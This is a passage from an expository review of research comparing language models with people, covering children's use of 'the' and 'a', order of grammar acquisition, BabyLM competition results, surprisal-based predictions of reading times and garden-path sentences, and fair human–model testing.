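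The hand-written rules for BLiMP and Zorro served the same purpose for language models. Based on the simulation, Aubret and Triesch also recommend improving the test by using the cube objects with gaps of more than 20 degrees, where matching similar views no longer gives the right answer.

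## Comparing models with the speech of young children

Most children talk by the age of two, so researchers can study their speech and no longer have to rely on how long children look at things. But young children cannot reliably say whether a sentence is grammatical. BLiMP's human scores come from adults, and there are no children's scores to compare with a model's.

The best-known attempt to test children's grammar directly is the wug test, which Jean Berko introduced in 1958. The experimenter shows a child a picture of an invented creature called a wug, then shows two of them and asks the child to complete the phrase "two ...". Because the word is invented, a child who says "wugs" must have applied a rule. Children don't answer reliably until first grade, at about age six. Vázquez Martínez and Yang (2026) point out in *Measuring Form and Function in Language Models* that children follow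 the plural rule in their own speech by age two. They attribute the gap of about four years to the difficulty of learning a new word and using it in a laboratory.

### Measuring grammar in recorded speech

Child language researchers mostly work from recordings of ordinary conversation. Roger Brown proposed a criterion in 1973 that many such studies can apply: a child has acquired a piece of grammar once they produce it correctly in at least 90% of the places where adults must use it. English-speaking children meet this standard for "the" and "a" almost as soon as they start using them. But they might have memorised phrases such as "the bathroom" and "a bath" without knowing that either word can go with any singular noun.

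A common check is overlap, the share of nouns used with "the" or "a" that a speaker uses with both. In children's speech it is usually between 20% and 40%, lower than in their parents' speech, and some researchers concluded that children know only fixed combinations. However, overlap also depends on how much a person talks, because a noun that occurs only once cannot occur with both words.

In 2013 Charles Yang worked out how much overlap to expect from a speaker who combines the two words freely with nouns. The calculation assumes that noun frequencies follow Zipf's law, so that the second most common noun occurs half as often as the first, the third a third as often, and so on. With k different nouns, the noun of rank r makes up this share of all the combinations:

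p = 1 / (r × H), where H = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/k

It also allows for most nouns having a favourite partner. The bias b is the share of combinations in which a noun appears with its more frequent determiner ("the" or "a"). In a billion-word corpus of American English, b is 0.82. In a sample of n combinations, the chance that a given noun appears with both determiners is

E = 1 − (1 − (1 − b)p)ⁿ − (1 − bp)ⁿ + (1 − p)ⁿ

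The first subtraction removes the cases where the noun never appears with its less frequent determiner, and the second removes those where it never appears with its more frequent one. Both subtractions remove the case where the noun doesn't appear at all, so the last term adds it back once. The expected overlap is the average of E over all the nouns.

Suppose a recording contains 11 combinations of three nouns:

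| Noun | With "the" | With "a" | Share under Zipf's law | Chance of appearing with both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| dog | 4 | 2 | 6/11 | 0.68 |
| ball | 0 | 3 | 3/11 | 0.40 |
| bath | 0 | 2 | 2/11 | 0.25 |

Only "dog" appears with both, so the overlap is 0.33. The bias is (4 + 3 + 2)/11, or 0.82. The expected overlap is the average of the last column, 0.44, or 1.3 nouns out of three. The nearest whole number is one, which matches the child's result, so the low overlap is no evidence of memorised phrases. If there were 110 combinations of the same three nouns with the same bias, the expected overlap would be 0.99, and a child who still used only "dog" with both would probably be repeating fixed phrases.

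To use "the" and "a" properly, speakers have to choose the one that suits the conversation as well as combine them freely with nouns. In one recording, a mother offers to make a gate and the child answers "Found a gate", keeping her determiner. In another, a mother asks whether the child has ever had an itch and the child says "That's the itch over there." The other determiner would be grammatical in both replies but would sound wrong. Lila Gleitman and Yang proposed measuring this with the transitional probability of reference (TPR), the share of cases in which a speaker switches determiner when using a noun that the other person has just used with "the" or "a". The TPR for these two replies together is 0.5, because only the second child switches.

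### Putting a model in the child's place

Vázquez Martínez and Yang used both measures to compare language models with 12 English-speaking children aged two to three, whose conversations with their mothers make up the Manchester Corpus. They tested the model at each point where a child had said "the" or "a" before a singular noun. They gave it the conversation up to that point and the rest of the child's sentence, then measured the probability it assigned to each determiner, which did not require it to answer questions or judge sentences.

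Models such as RoBERTa learn to fill in hidden words using the text on both sides, so the researchers hid the determiner and recorded the model's probability for each option. For models that read from left to right, they put each determiner in the sentence and compared the probabilities of the resulting sentences. They counted "an" as "a" throughout.

They used these probabilities to calculate the overlap and TPR that each model would produce on average. For example, a model that gave "the" a probability of 0.2 after the mother's "a gate" and 0.7 after her "an itch" would have a TPR of (0.2 + 0.7)/2, or 0.45. A model met the overlap benchmark if its overlap did not differ significantly from the expected value across the 12 conversations. It met the TPR benchmark if its TPR did not differ significantly from 0.215, the value for adults talking to each other.

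The children met both benchmarks, and so did their mothers. The mothers' higher overlap reflects how much they talked, with 6.2 combinations per noun against the children's 4.2. The researchers then tested 45 models, including entries and reference models from BabyLM, a yearly competition to train language models on no more than 10 or 100 million words. These are some of the results:

| Speaker or model | Training text | Overlap | Expected overlap | TPR | Same choice as the child | Benchmarks met |
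| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Children | – | 0.251 | 0.242 | 0.226 | – | Both |
| Mothers | – | 0.301 | 0.320 | 0.200 | – | Both |
| LTG-BERT (British National Corpus) | 100 million words | 0.314 | 0.287 | 0.225 | 86.6% | Both |
| RoBERTa-base | About 30 billion words | 0.323 | 0.292 | 0.239 | 85.3% | Both |
| GPT-BERT | 100 million words | 0.314 | 0.288 | 0.247 | 89.8% | Overlap |
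| GPT-2 | About 8 billion tokens | 0.349 | 0.305 | 0.252 | 83.5% | Neither |
| BabyLlama | 10 million words | 0.327 | 0.296 | 0.257 | 87.0% | Overlap |
| LTG-BERT (2024) | 10 million words | 0.287 | 0.280 | 0.433 | 64.0% | Overlap |
| BabyBERTa | 5 million words | 0.014 | 0.014 | 0.497 | 58.0% | Overlap |

Thirty models met the overlap benchmark, but four of those chose the same determiner almost every time. One of the four, BabyBERTa, nearly always chose "a", so its actual and expected overlap were both close to zero. The models that failed all had more overlap than expected, whereas memorised phrases would have produced less.

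Only two of the 45 models met both benchmarks, and those two had trained on far more words than a toddler hears. Vázquez Martínez and Yang estimate that the children had heard 10 to 20 million words, and that perhaps only 5 to 10 million of these helped with grammar, since children spend their first year mainly learning the sounds of the language.

### What the determiner results mean

The amount of training text does not explain which models succeeded. One of the two that did, an LTG-BERT, was trained on 100 million words from the British National Corpus. RoBERTa-large and three models trained on a billion words all failed the TPR benchmark, although 100 million words is the upper limit in BabyLM. A second LTG-BERT of the same size was trained on 100 million words from the BabyLM corpus and processed as many tokens in total, but its TPR was 0.314, even though the BabyLM corpus includes the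 Manchester conversations and the British National Corpus does not. The content of the text must therefore matter, though Vázquez Martínez and Yang say it is not clear what causes success or failure.

The difference between passing and failing was also small. RoBERTa-base passed with a TPR of 0.239, and GPT-BERT failed with 0.247 although it agreed with the children more often. Individual children ranged from 0.145 to 0.307, so BabyLlama's 0.257 would be unremarkable in a child. BabyLlama was trained on only 10 million words, but these included the Manchester Corpus, so it may have memorized some of the answers.

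The TPRs are more informative than the verdicts. Choosing at random between the two determiners would give a TPR of 0.5. The 10-million-word LTG-BERT, at 0.433, made little use of what the mother had just said, and many other BabyLM models did no better. Their failure is good evidence that these models had not learned how speakers use "the" and "a" in conversation. Ten million words may still be enough to learn this from, because BabyLlama came much closer with the same amount.

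Passing the TPR benchmark is weaker evidence, because a program could pass by repeating the mother's determiner in a random 78.5% of cases. Measuring agreement with the children's actual choices would detect such a program, and GPT-BERT did better on that measure than both models that passed the benchmark.

The study tested no models with a billion parameters or more, because running the 45 smaller ones took about two weeks. Its results therefore do not show how today's leading models would perform.

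### Do models learn in the same order as children?

A model can end up with the same language skills as a child but acquire them differently. To compare how the two learn, Evanson, Lakretz and King (2023), in *Language acquisition*, trained 48 models with the GPT-2 architecture from scratch on the same Wikipedia text. The models differed only in the random seed, which set the starting parameters and the order of the text. Every 100 training steps, the researchers tested each model on 96 sets of test items, mostly minimal pairs. The models learned the skills tested by these sets in similar orders, with an average correlation of 0.74 between runs.

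The children's data came from an earlier study of 54 Hebrew speakers aged 18 months to almost six years. Its authors recorded a sample of each child's speech, about 150 utterances long, and counted a structure as learned if it occurred at least once. They found three stages. Evanson and colleagues took one structure from each and matched it with a test of subject-verb agreement:

| Stage | Structure in the children's speech | Test for the models |
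| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Simple sentences | Agreement in simple sentences |
| 2 | Questions with words like "what" | Agreement in questions |
| 3 | Relative clauses ("the boy that I saw") | Agreement across a relative clause |

In 46 of the 48 runs, the models learned the three in the same order as children. The paper puts the probability of this happening by chance at about 10⁻³⁶, but that figure assumes the runs were independent. The runs shared a design and a training text, and they tended to produce the same order. If that order had matched the children's by luck, nearly all the runs would have matched. The result is therefore closer to a single match among six possible orders, which has a one in six probability by chance.

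The models also match the children less closely than they seem to. The children produced relative clauses, while the models only had to prefer the right verb form in sentences that contained one. When the noun next to the verb differed in number from the subject, the models did no better than chance on the relative clauses. They had apparently passed the tests for the third stage by making the verb agree with the nearest noun. A larger GPT-2, trained on over 200 times as much text, got more than 75% of these cases right. Evanson and colleagues add that simple sentences are more common than complex ones, so frequency alone could produce the shared order.

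Studies that compare how children and language models learn the same piece of grammar have mixed results. In *Large Language Models and Children Have Different Learning Trajectories in Determiner Acquisition*, La Fiandra, Fernandez Echeverri and colleagues compared speech samples from four children with copies of a small model, Pythia-70m, saved at successive points in its training. The children began by leaving determiners (words such as "a" and "the") out and mainly using "a", and the model acquired them in a different order. But in *Using computational modeling to validate the onset of productive determiner–noun combinations*, Alhama, Foushee and colleagues (2024) found parallels between 64 children and a model in when new combinations appeared. They could tell which of the model's combinations were new because they knew its entire input, which is impossible with a child. Vázquez Martínez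 and Yang object that the children may have heard their "new" combinations when nobody was recording.

Shah and Varma (2025) warn in *The potential – and the pitfalls – of using pre-trained language models* that the order in which a model learns may also depend on the order of its training text. Evanson and colleagues partly addressed this by shuffling the text differently in each run. Studies of a single training run, such as the one with Pythia-70m, cannot rule out this effect.

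### BabyLM results in 2025 and 2026

BabyLM now requires competitors to submit copies of their models from different points in training. *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) reports that BLiMP scores rose with training in all models, while scores on a version of the wug test did not change over the first 10 to 50 million words and then began to climb. In this test, a model assigns probabilities to possible past tenses of an invented verb, such as "ved", "veeded" and "vode" for "veed". The score is the correlation between these probabilities and people's preferences, so it measures resemblance to people rather than correctness.

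The 2025 competition gave separate awards for language tasks and human-likeness, and in the 10-million-word category they went to very different models. The language-task winner scored 58.3 on language tasks and 8.4 on human-likeness, while the human-likeness winner scored 53.2 on language tasks and 31.5 on human-likeness. In the 100-million-word category, no entry matched the overall score of the organisers' best reference model, which used the previous year's winning design. The competition report also describes a study of conversational norms, such as being relevant and informative, in which models trained on 100 million words performed well below children.

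Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon (2026), in *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax*, reviewed results from BabyLM and related work. GPT-BERT had the best BLiMP scores, 81% after training on 10 million words and 86% after 100 million, compared with 88.6% for individual adults. They consider the adult figure a fair standard because studies suggest that children process syntax like adults by about age five, after hearing some 50 million words. Scores were lower on PoSH-Bench, a 2026 set of minimal pairs for constructions that children supposedly hear too rarely to learn from examples alone. A GPT-2 trained on 10 million words got 65% right but was barely above chance on forming questions, and training on 50 million words did not help with those.

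GPT-BERT set its record under older rules, which until 2025 let competitors run the same text through a model as often as they liked. Vázquez Martínez and Yang estimate that the version trained on 100 million words processed about 31 billion tokens, which means a few hundred passes through the text. The limit is now about ten passes. As of 6 May 2026, the best BLiMP score in that year's competition was 80.75%, according to *Right Tool, Right Job* (2026). The best scores on similar tests were 81.7% for Dutch and 78.6% for Chinese.

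The 2026 evaluation, as listed in *Subword Segmental BabyLMs* (2026), no longer includes a wug test. It measures how closely models resemble people by using reading times and by checking whether models learn words in the same order as children. This last measure is the only one on the list that uses data from children.

### Is the number of words a fair measure?

BabyLM limits training data to 100 million words, roughly the number a 13-year-old has heard, according to *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (2026). Meta's Llama 3 trained on about 15 trillion tokens, over 100,000 times as many. The limit removes most of the difference in quantity, but it doesn't make a model's training equivalent to a child's experience.

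Repetition gives the models an advantage over children. Even under the current rules, a model can process a billion words by going through 100 million words ten times, whereas a child hears each conversation once. The BabyLM organisers allow that children may go on learning from what they remember, but they chose the limit because they judge hundreds of repetitions implausible (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026, *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual*). The LTG-BERT that met both benchmarks, one of the models that score best on determiners, processed about 124 billion tokens from its 100 million words, or roughly a thousand passes.

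The content differs too. In the organisers' 2026 corpus, 28 of the 100 million words come from conversations with children. Most of the rest come from children's stories, film subtitles and simplified Wikipedia articles. The models get all of it as text, which the BabySLM results showed is easier to learn from than speech. Competitors can also supply their own text, and only about a tenth of the text used to train GPT-BERT was speech to children.

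Bazin and colleagues found no consistent benefit from training models on more speech addressed to children. In one study, GPT-2 models trained on 4.3 million words of such speech got the same BLiMP score as those trained on 4.3 million words of Wikipedia. Bazin and colleagues infer that models and children learn in different ways. They may be right, but the test could also explain the result, since BLiMP's sentences and vocabulary are unlike a toddler's. Researchers also disagree about how much children need speech addressed to them. Tsimane children in Bolivia hear very little of it, while studies of children learning English suggest that overheard speech helps them little. If overheard speech does help little, counting every word within earshot overstates how much useful language a child hears.

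In other respects, a word count understates what a child gets. Children see what people are talking about, follow their gestures and get answers when they speak. The child who said "That's the itch over there", for example, could see or feel the itch, but the models had only the transcript. BabyLM has tried to supply some of what is missing with pictures and with feedback from larger models. According to Choshen and colleagues, none of the entries trained with pictures had beaten the organisers' own reference models, and none trained with feedback had beaten the best text-only entries. These attempts have been few, and a captioned photograph conveys much less than being in the room with the speaker.

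## Predicting how long people take to read

Reading allows a finer comparison than children's speech, because we can compare the time a reader spends on each word with the surprisal a model assigns to it. Surprisal theory, which John Hale proposed in 2001 and Roger Levy developed in 2008, holds that the time a reader spends on a word rises in proportion to its surprisal.

A minimal pair tests only whether a model assigns a higher probability to the right sentence. Surprisal theory also predicts how many milliseconds an unexpected word should add to reading time, so a model can pass every minimal pair and still get the reading times wrong.

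### Why an unexpected word should take longer

The theory assumes that readers consider many ways an unfinished sentence could continue, each with its own probability. Every new word rules out some of them and makes the rest more probable. Suppose the continuations that remain after a word had a combined probability of one eighth before it. Each becomes eight times as probable, a change of log₂ 8 = 3 bits, which is also the word's surprisal. A word that everyone expected rules out almost nothing, so it should take almost no extra time to read.

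In the strongest form of the theory, surprisal accounts for all differences in difficulty, so rare words, complicated syntax and ambiguity slow readers only to the extent that they make words harder to predict.

To test this, researchers need to know how predictable each word is. They traditionally ask people to complete a fragment such as "I purchased a". Oh and Linzen (2025) point out in *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman* that this works badly for improbable words. Measuring how much more predictable "banana" is than "cassowary" could take many millions of participants. A language model supplies both probabilities immediately, but if the reading times predicted from them are wrong, either the theory is wrong or the model's probabilities don't match readers' expectations, and much of the dispute is about which.

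### Turning bits into milliseconds

Most of the data come from two methods. In self-paced reading, a person presses a key to reveal each word and hide the previous one, and the time between key presses counts as that word's reading time. In eye tracking, a device records where a person's eyes rest and for how long as they read normally.

Long and rare words take longer in any context, so researchers first fit a regression without surprisal:

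reading time = a + b₁ × length + b₂ × frequency + b₃ × position in the sentence

They then add a further term, b₄ × surprisal, and measure how much better the equation fits. Most versions also include properties of the preceding words, because a difficult word often slows readers on the next word or two. The gain in fit is a difference in log-likelihood:

ΔLL = log P(reading times | regression with surprisal) − log P(reading times | regression without it)

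If adding surprisal to a regression makes each of 10,000 reading times 1% more probable on average, ΔLL is about 100 (using natural logarithms). Adding a predictor nearly always improves a regression's fit to the data used to estimate it, so *Beyond Static and Linear* (2026) estimates the regressions on one part of the data and computes ΔLL on another.

Surprisal passes this test on ordinary text. *The Depth of a Prediction* (2026) cites studies in which it improved predictions of reading times in eleven languages. In six English datasets with over 2.2 million data points, each additional bit of surprisal added the same amount of reading time.

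Huang, Arehalli and colleagues (2024), in *Large-scale benchmark yields no evidence that language model surprisal explains syntactic disambiguation*, estimated that amount for self-paced reading and GPT-2. Each bit of surprisal added 1.12 milliseconds to the word itself, 1.12 to the next word, 0.58 to the one after that and 0.24 to the third. Suppose one word has 10 bits more surprisal than another, which makes it about a thousand times less probable. The predicted cost is

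10 × (1.12 + 1.12 + 0.58 + 0.24) = 30.6 ms, spread over four words.

This effect is small. In the same study, a regression without surprisal explained the differences between words in ordinary sentences about as well as one with it. *N-gram-like Language Models Predict Naturalistic Reading Time Best* (2026) also cites evidence that word frequency alone accounts for much of surprisal's apparent effect. A good fit to ordinary text is therefore weak evidence that surprisal explains all reading difficulty.

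### Sentences that mislead the reader

A garden-path sentence misleads readers at first, like the earlier one about the dog and the vet. Another is "The girl fed the lamb remained calm", which means that someone fed the lamb to the girl, and she remained calm. The garden-path effect is the extra time readers need compared with a version that prevents the mistake, here "The girl who was fed the lamb remained calm". Such sentences are rare in stories and newspapers, so a theory can fit reading times for those texts well without explaining the garden-path effect.

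Huang and colleagues tested them with 2,000 participants, far more than earlier studies had used. Each participant read 40 ordinary sentences and 52 test sentences, with only four of any one type so that people would not get used to it. Between 220 and 440 people read each test sentence. The researchers used the ordinary sentences alone to estimate how much reading time each bit of surprisal adds, then used that estimate to predict reading times in the test sentences. If surprisal is the whole explanation, each bit should add the same amount of time in both kinds of sentence.

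The table gives the slowdown on the word after the critical one, where it was usually largest:

| Difficult version (critical word in bold) | Easier version | Extra time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The girl fed the lamb **remained** … | The girl who was fed the lamb **remained** … | 202 ms |
| When the girl attacked the lamb **remained** … | When the girl attacked, the lamb **remained** … | 150 ms |
| The girl found the lamb **remained** … | The girl found that the lamb **remained** … | 64 ms |
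| \*Whenever the nurse calls, the doctors **stops** … | Whenever the nurse calls, the doctor **stops** … | 57 ms |
| Janet charmed the executive of the assistants who **decides** … | Janet charmed the executive of the assistant who **decides** … | 27 ms |

For the first type, both GPT-2 and an LSTM predicted a slowdown of about 7 milliseconds. People slowed down 10 times as much as predicted for "found", 7 times as much for the agreement error and 5 times as much for the sentence about Janet. The models also predicted similar slowdowns for the first three types, though people found some much harder than others. Within a type, the models' predictions explained at most about half of the measurable differences between sentences.

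Timkey, Dillon and Linzen (2026), in *Why are language models less surprised than humans?*, give a simplified calculation for the first type. Over the critical word and the two after it, GPT-2's surprisal is about 4 bits higher in the misleading version. At roughly 2 milliseconds per bit, that predicts

4 bits × 2 ms per bit = 8 ms.

People took over 300 milliseconds longer.

One would expect a difference of 4 bits if GPT-2 gave the correct interpretation a probability of about 1 in 16 before reaching "remained". Predicting 300 milliseconds at the same rate would require a difference of 150 bits, or a probability of about 1 in 10⁴⁵. A somewhat better estimate of readers' expectations could not raise the difference from 4 bits to 150.

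GPT-2 does well here by the standards of a test such as SyntaxGym, because its surprisal rises where it should. But people correctly answered only 44% of comprehension questions such as "Did the girl feed the lamb?" for sentences of this type, compared with 91% for ordinary sentences. GPT-2 fails as an account of human reading because the ambiguity affects it less than it affects people.

### When readers go back

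One possible defence of surprisal theory is that the extra reading time per bit of surprisal rises steeply for very unexpected words. Timkey, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested this with eye tracking in *Eye movements reveal a dissociation between prediction and structural processing difficulty*. They recorded 368 people reading the same materials and calculated surprisal in 409 ways, using models of several designs with up to 12 billion parameters.

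They then compared misleading and ordinary sentences in which the relevant words had the same surprisal. When a word had 12 to 15 bits of surprisal, readers who looked back from the next word took an average of 802 milliseconds to get past that next word in ordinary sentences and 1,840 in misleading ones. No formula that predicts reading time from surprisal alone can produce both figures.

Eye tracking also separates the occasions when readers carried on from those when they went back. At the critical word, averaged over the three types of garden-path sentence, the results were:

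| Effect of the misleading version | Readers | Closest model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Extra time on the word when the eyes then moved forward | 17 ms | 12 ms |
| Increase in how often the eyes moved back | 92% | 8% |
| Extra time before getting past the word when the eyes moved back | 313 ms | 29 ms |

Surprisal predicts uninterrupted reading fairly well but rereading very badly. Timkey and colleagues infer that a second process starts when a reader cannot fit a word into the sentence. This would also explain the earlier results. An average slowdown of 200 milliseconds could mean that every reader slows by that much, or that one in five slows by a full second and the others not at all. Self-paced reading cannot distinguish these cases, but the eye movements are more consistent with something like the second.

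The evidence that the predictions match forward reading is weaker than the evidence that they fail for rereading. The true value of the 17-millisecond estimate could plausibly be anywhere from 6 to 27 milliseconds. The researchers also sorted the trials by eye movements, so the forward trials may be mostly those in which the reader was never misled. If so, they provide little evidence about how long readers take to recover from a wrong interpretation.

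### Better predictors, worse fit

The second misfit appears in ordinary text. Until about 2022, studies found that models that predicted the next word better also fit reading times better. Oh and Schuler (2022), in *Why Does Surprisal From Larger Transformer-Based Language Models Provide a Poorer Fit*, found the reverse for larger models. They tested 17 models from three families, with 124 million to 66 billion parameters. Their data were key-press times from 181 people reading ten stories and eye movements from ten people reading newspaper editorials. In every family and on both datasets, each model fit reading times worse than the next smaller one.

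The fit of a single model can also rise and then fall as it trains. *Transformer-Based Language Model Surprisal Predicts Human Reading Times Best* (2023) finds that most models of current sizes fit best after about two billion tokens and then diverge from human expectations. The paper attributes this mainly to the amount of training text. But even two billion tokens is about 20 times the number of words a 13-year-old has heard.

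Wilcox, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Bigger is not always better*, attribute the decline to the combination of large models and large training sets. One explanation they report is that the largest models predict rare words better than people can, and so predict faster reading than researchers observe. Oh and Linzen give the example "Elvis Presley was born in the city of Tupelo". Suppose a model gives "Tupelo" a probability of 80%, or 0.3 bits, while a reader who doesn't know the fact gives it 1 in 1,000, or 10 bits. At 2 milliseconds per bit, the model's predicted reading time is about 19 milliseconds too short.

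The errors that Oh and Schuler found fit this explanation. Larger models increasingly underestimated the time people spent on nouns and adjectives, including names, and overestimated the time they spent on function words such as conjunctions. This evidence is correlational, but Oh and Linzen also cite a study that varied the training. Training on some additional text from biology and physics textbooks made models better at predicting how experts in those fields read, but too much made them worse.

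Oh and Linzen add a second cause, short-term memory. A transformer has direct access to every earlier word in its input. When a passage is repeated, such models predict the second occurrence almost perfectly, while people speed up much less than they would if they remembered it word for word.

*N-gram-like Language Models Predict Naturalistic Reading Time Best* reports that models predict reading times best when they behave like n-gram models, which rely on the simple statistics of short word sequences. Oh and Linzen consider actual n-gram models too limited, since people's predictions depend on more than a few words of context. Both claims may be right, because how well a model fits reading times over a whole text depends mostly on the text's many easy words, for which long contexts matter least.

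The decline may not be universal. *A Systematic Analysis of the Predictive Power of LM Surprisal in Reading Chinese* (2026) raises the possibility that it depends on genre, and two collections of English text are not enough to settle the question. In the eye-tracking study, models with more parameters and more training text also did worse on garden-path sentences, predicting smaller effects that were further from those measured in people.

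In most tests of grammar, models that are better at language score higher, but a model can predict reading times less well because it knows a fact such as where Elvis was born. A poor fit is therefore no evidence that a model lacks some piece of linguistic knowledge, and it can mean that the model knows or remembers more than the reader.

### Making models forget more and read less

If models predict the next word too well, one remedy is to limit their memory. Oh and Linzen cite several studies in which models predicted ordinary reading times better when they gave more weight to recent words or saw only the last few. They also cite an exception, a 2025 study in which Thamma and Heilbron found that human-like forgetting made predictions of reading times worse.

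Adding memory limits to models has done little to improve their predictions for garden-path sentences. The eye-tracking study included two models that forget parts of the context at random, and they did no better than the others. Huang and colleagues had expected forgetting to make the predictions worse, if anything, because a reader with an imperfect memory of "When the girl attacked the lamb" might imagine a comma after "attacked", which would remove the difficulty.

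A more specific proposal is that people keep only a few interpretations in mind, while models keep many. Timkey, Dillon and Linzen tested this with networks that build explicit syntactic trees. The probability of the next word w is then an average over the trees s that the network is still considering:

P(w | context) = Σ P(w | s, context) × P(s | context)

The researchers varied the maximum number of trees from 1 to 1,000. Garden-path effects were generally larger with about 2 to 10 trees than with hundreds, but still far too small. They remained too small even when the researchers removed every tree with the correct interpretation, because the networks gave words like "remained" too much probability even under an interpretation that made them ungrammatical. Considering more trees also improved the fit to ordinary sentences, so no single limit would suit both kinds of sentence.

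Another remedy is to train on less text. Wilcox and colleagues recommend training standard models on about as much text as a person encounters, and Oh and Linzen suggest BabyLM as a starting point. In 2025 it was unknown whether training on BabyLM's text would fix the models' excessive memory. It is unlikely to fix the garden-path problem, because the main tree-building networks had already trained on BabyLM's 100 million words.

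### Adding to surprisal or replacing it

The eye movements make reanalysis the most promising addition to surprisal. On this account, surprisal determines a word's reading time when reading goes smoothly, and readers need extra time when they have to reinterpret the sentence. This could also explain why the ungrammatical "the doctors stops" slowed people less than the grammatical "The girl fed the lamb remained". Readers can't resolve the agreement error by reinterpreting the sentence, and Huang and colleagues suggest that they may have taken it for a typo.

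The sentence about Janet supports the same conclusion. In the easier version, either the executive or the assistant could be the one who decides. Both interpretations contribute to the probability of "decides", so surprisal theory predicts that people will read any version with only one possible interpretation more slowly. But people slowed down only when the verb had to go with the more distant noun, "executive", as one would expect if they had already settled on the nearer one. Some earlier studies did find the predicted pattern, perhaps because their comprehension questions required less careful reading.

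Reanalysis is not yet a complete theory. It needs to specify when a reader gives up on an interpretation and how long the repair takes, and existing proposals differ on both. Without these details, it could explain almost any slowdown after the fact.

Other researchers keep the idea of prediction but separate syntax from words. In *Syntactic Surprisal From Neural Models Predicts, But Underestimates, Human Processing Difficulty*, Arehalli, Dillon and Linzen (2022) estimated how predictable each word's syntactic role was and gave this syntactic surprisal its own slowdown per bit. The predicted garden-path effects grew but were still much too small. *Syntactic Belief Update as the Driver of Garden Path Processing Difficulty* (2026) argues that the difficulty comes from changes in beliefs about the sentence's structure, regardless of the particular words.

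Surprisal can also be computed from a model's intermediate layers. *The Depth of a Prediction* cites a study of 30 models that converted the hidden states at these layers into probabilities. The results fit several measures of reading time better than the model's final output did, and faster measures matched earlier layers. The researchers chose the best layer for each dataset after seeing the results, which may exaggerate the advantage. Still, the choice of layer may explain part of the mismatch between surprisal and reading times. Timkey and colleagues doubt that any layer would close the gap for rereading.

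Researchers can also link models to people more loosely, by predicting human responses from a model's hidden states. Huang and colleagues discuss studies that did this very successfully, especially for brain activity. But such methods fit a very large number of parameters to the human data, and they can work surprisingly well even with untrained networks. Predictions from surprisal use only a few conversion factors, so their successes and failures are easier to interpret.

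Researchers can also ask a model for reading times directly. In *To Words and Beyond*, Clark, Arriaga and colleagues (2026) had chat models estimate how many milliseconds an average reader would spend on each word. When the models were given no examples, their estimates explained about 27% of the variation in eye-tracking times but only 2–5% in self-paced reading times. After further training on 303 sentences with their eye-tracking times, GPT-4o-mini's estimates explained 57%, while two other models got worse. Even accurate estimates would not explain why a word takes as long to read as it does.

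*An Existence Proof for Neural Language Models That Can Explain Garden-Path Effects* (2026) defends surprisal as the only link. The researchers trained existing models further on garden-path sentences so that their surprisals matched human reading times more closely. The resulting model's surprisals could account for both garden-path effects and ordinary reading. The researchers then ask what evidence could refute surprisal theory, since one might construct a model with suitable expectations for any reading times.

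An independent measure of what people expect would make the theory easier to refute. If one person in 10,000 completed "The girl fed the lamb" with a verb such as "remained", the correct interpretation would have a surprisal of about 13 bits for people. At 2 milliseconds per bit, the theory would predict a slowdown of 27 milliseconds. If a model matched the reading times only by assigning a much higher surprisal, it would misrepresent what readers expect.

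## Giving people and models the same test

People in a self-paced reading experiment cannot look back at earlier words, while a transformer keeps access to all of them. When researchers compare scores, a difference like this can decide whether people or models come out ahead. They need to check at least seven things first:

| What should match | How the two tests can differ |
| --- | --- |
| Instructions | People get an explanation of the task, models only the question |
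| Practice | People do training trials with feedback, models start cold |
| Context | People see each item afresh, while a model has its earlier answers in the same conversation |
| Access to the text | People have to remember a statement that a model can still consult |
| Response format | People press one of two keys, models write a paragraph |
| Scoring | People judge single sentences, while researchers compare a model's probabilities for two |
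| Subjects | Hundreds of different people face one model that researchers run repeatedly |

*A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance* adds that people and models should get identical trials and that the people should be new to the task. Even when these conditions are met, the test may not be equal.

### Species-fair comparisons

Researchers who study animals have long had this problem. *Thinking Animals*, a review of a book on animal cognition, warns that presenting several species with the same task is not yet "giving the same test". Voudouris, Cheke and Schulz (2025), in *Bringing Comparative Cognition To Computers*, describe early studies that found dogs unable to keep track of hidden objects. The experimenter put a reward in a container, moved the container behind a screen, left the reward there and showed the dog the empty container. Dogs often failed to find the reward.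 Later research found that the container had distracted them and they were tracking it instead. Other tests suggest that dogs do know where hidden objects are.

Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, argues that comparisons between people and machines should be "species-fair" too. This means that success or failure should not depend on limitations unrelated to the ability in question. Firestone describes three ways to achieve this, mostly with examples from image recognition:

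- Limit the machine like a person. Changes too small for people to see can make a network classify a picture of a cat as a dog. When researchers put a model of the human retina in front of several networks, the changes that still fooled them made the cat look doglike to people as well.
- Limit people like the machine. Some networks label a meaningless pattern "crossword puzzle", but they have to choose from a fixed list of labels. People who had to choose from the same labels agreed with the networks more often than chance would predict.
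- Give each a different task that serves the same purpose. Experiments on reward use water for rats, stickers for children and money for adults. Paying all three in dollars would be identical treatment but not an equal test.

A test can be unfair to a language model even when people get the same wording. Voudouris and colleagues point out that models receive text as tokens, so a model may receive "100" as a single unit rather than as three digits. This makes a sum like 100100100 + 999999 harder for a model than the arithmetic alone would, and models do much better when researchers reduce the tokenization problem.

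A fair test can also confirm a difference. Chimpanzees that grow up among people don't learn to speak, but this could be because of their vocal tracts. Researchers therefore taught sign language to a chimpanzee named Nim Chimpsky, who learned some signs and short phrases but no syntax. Firestone thinks a difference that remains after such an accommodation is more likely to be a deep one. So someone who blames a failure on a limitation has to show that removing the limitation changes the result, or at least give a reason to expect that it would.

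### Who kissed whom

The most detailed dispute about such matching for language models concerns 40 short puzzles. Critics had objected to grammaticality judgments, so Dentella, Günther and colleagues (2024) used these puzzles instead in *Testing AI on language comprehension tasks reveals insensitivity to underlying meaning*. In one puzzle, the statement is "John deceived Mary and Lucy was deceived by Mary" and the question is whether Mary deceived Lucy. The answer is yes. All the puzzles use common verbs, name three or five people, and avoid negation and pronouns.

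The researchers tested seven chat models between December 2023 and February 2024. They asked each question three times with no limit on the reply and three times with the instruction to answer in one word. They also tested 400 people, each of whom answered half the questions three times. People got 90% right. The models as a group did no better than chance, although GPT-4 got 83% and Llama 2 and Falcon each got 66%. Dentella and colleagues concluded that the models lacked a real understanding of language.

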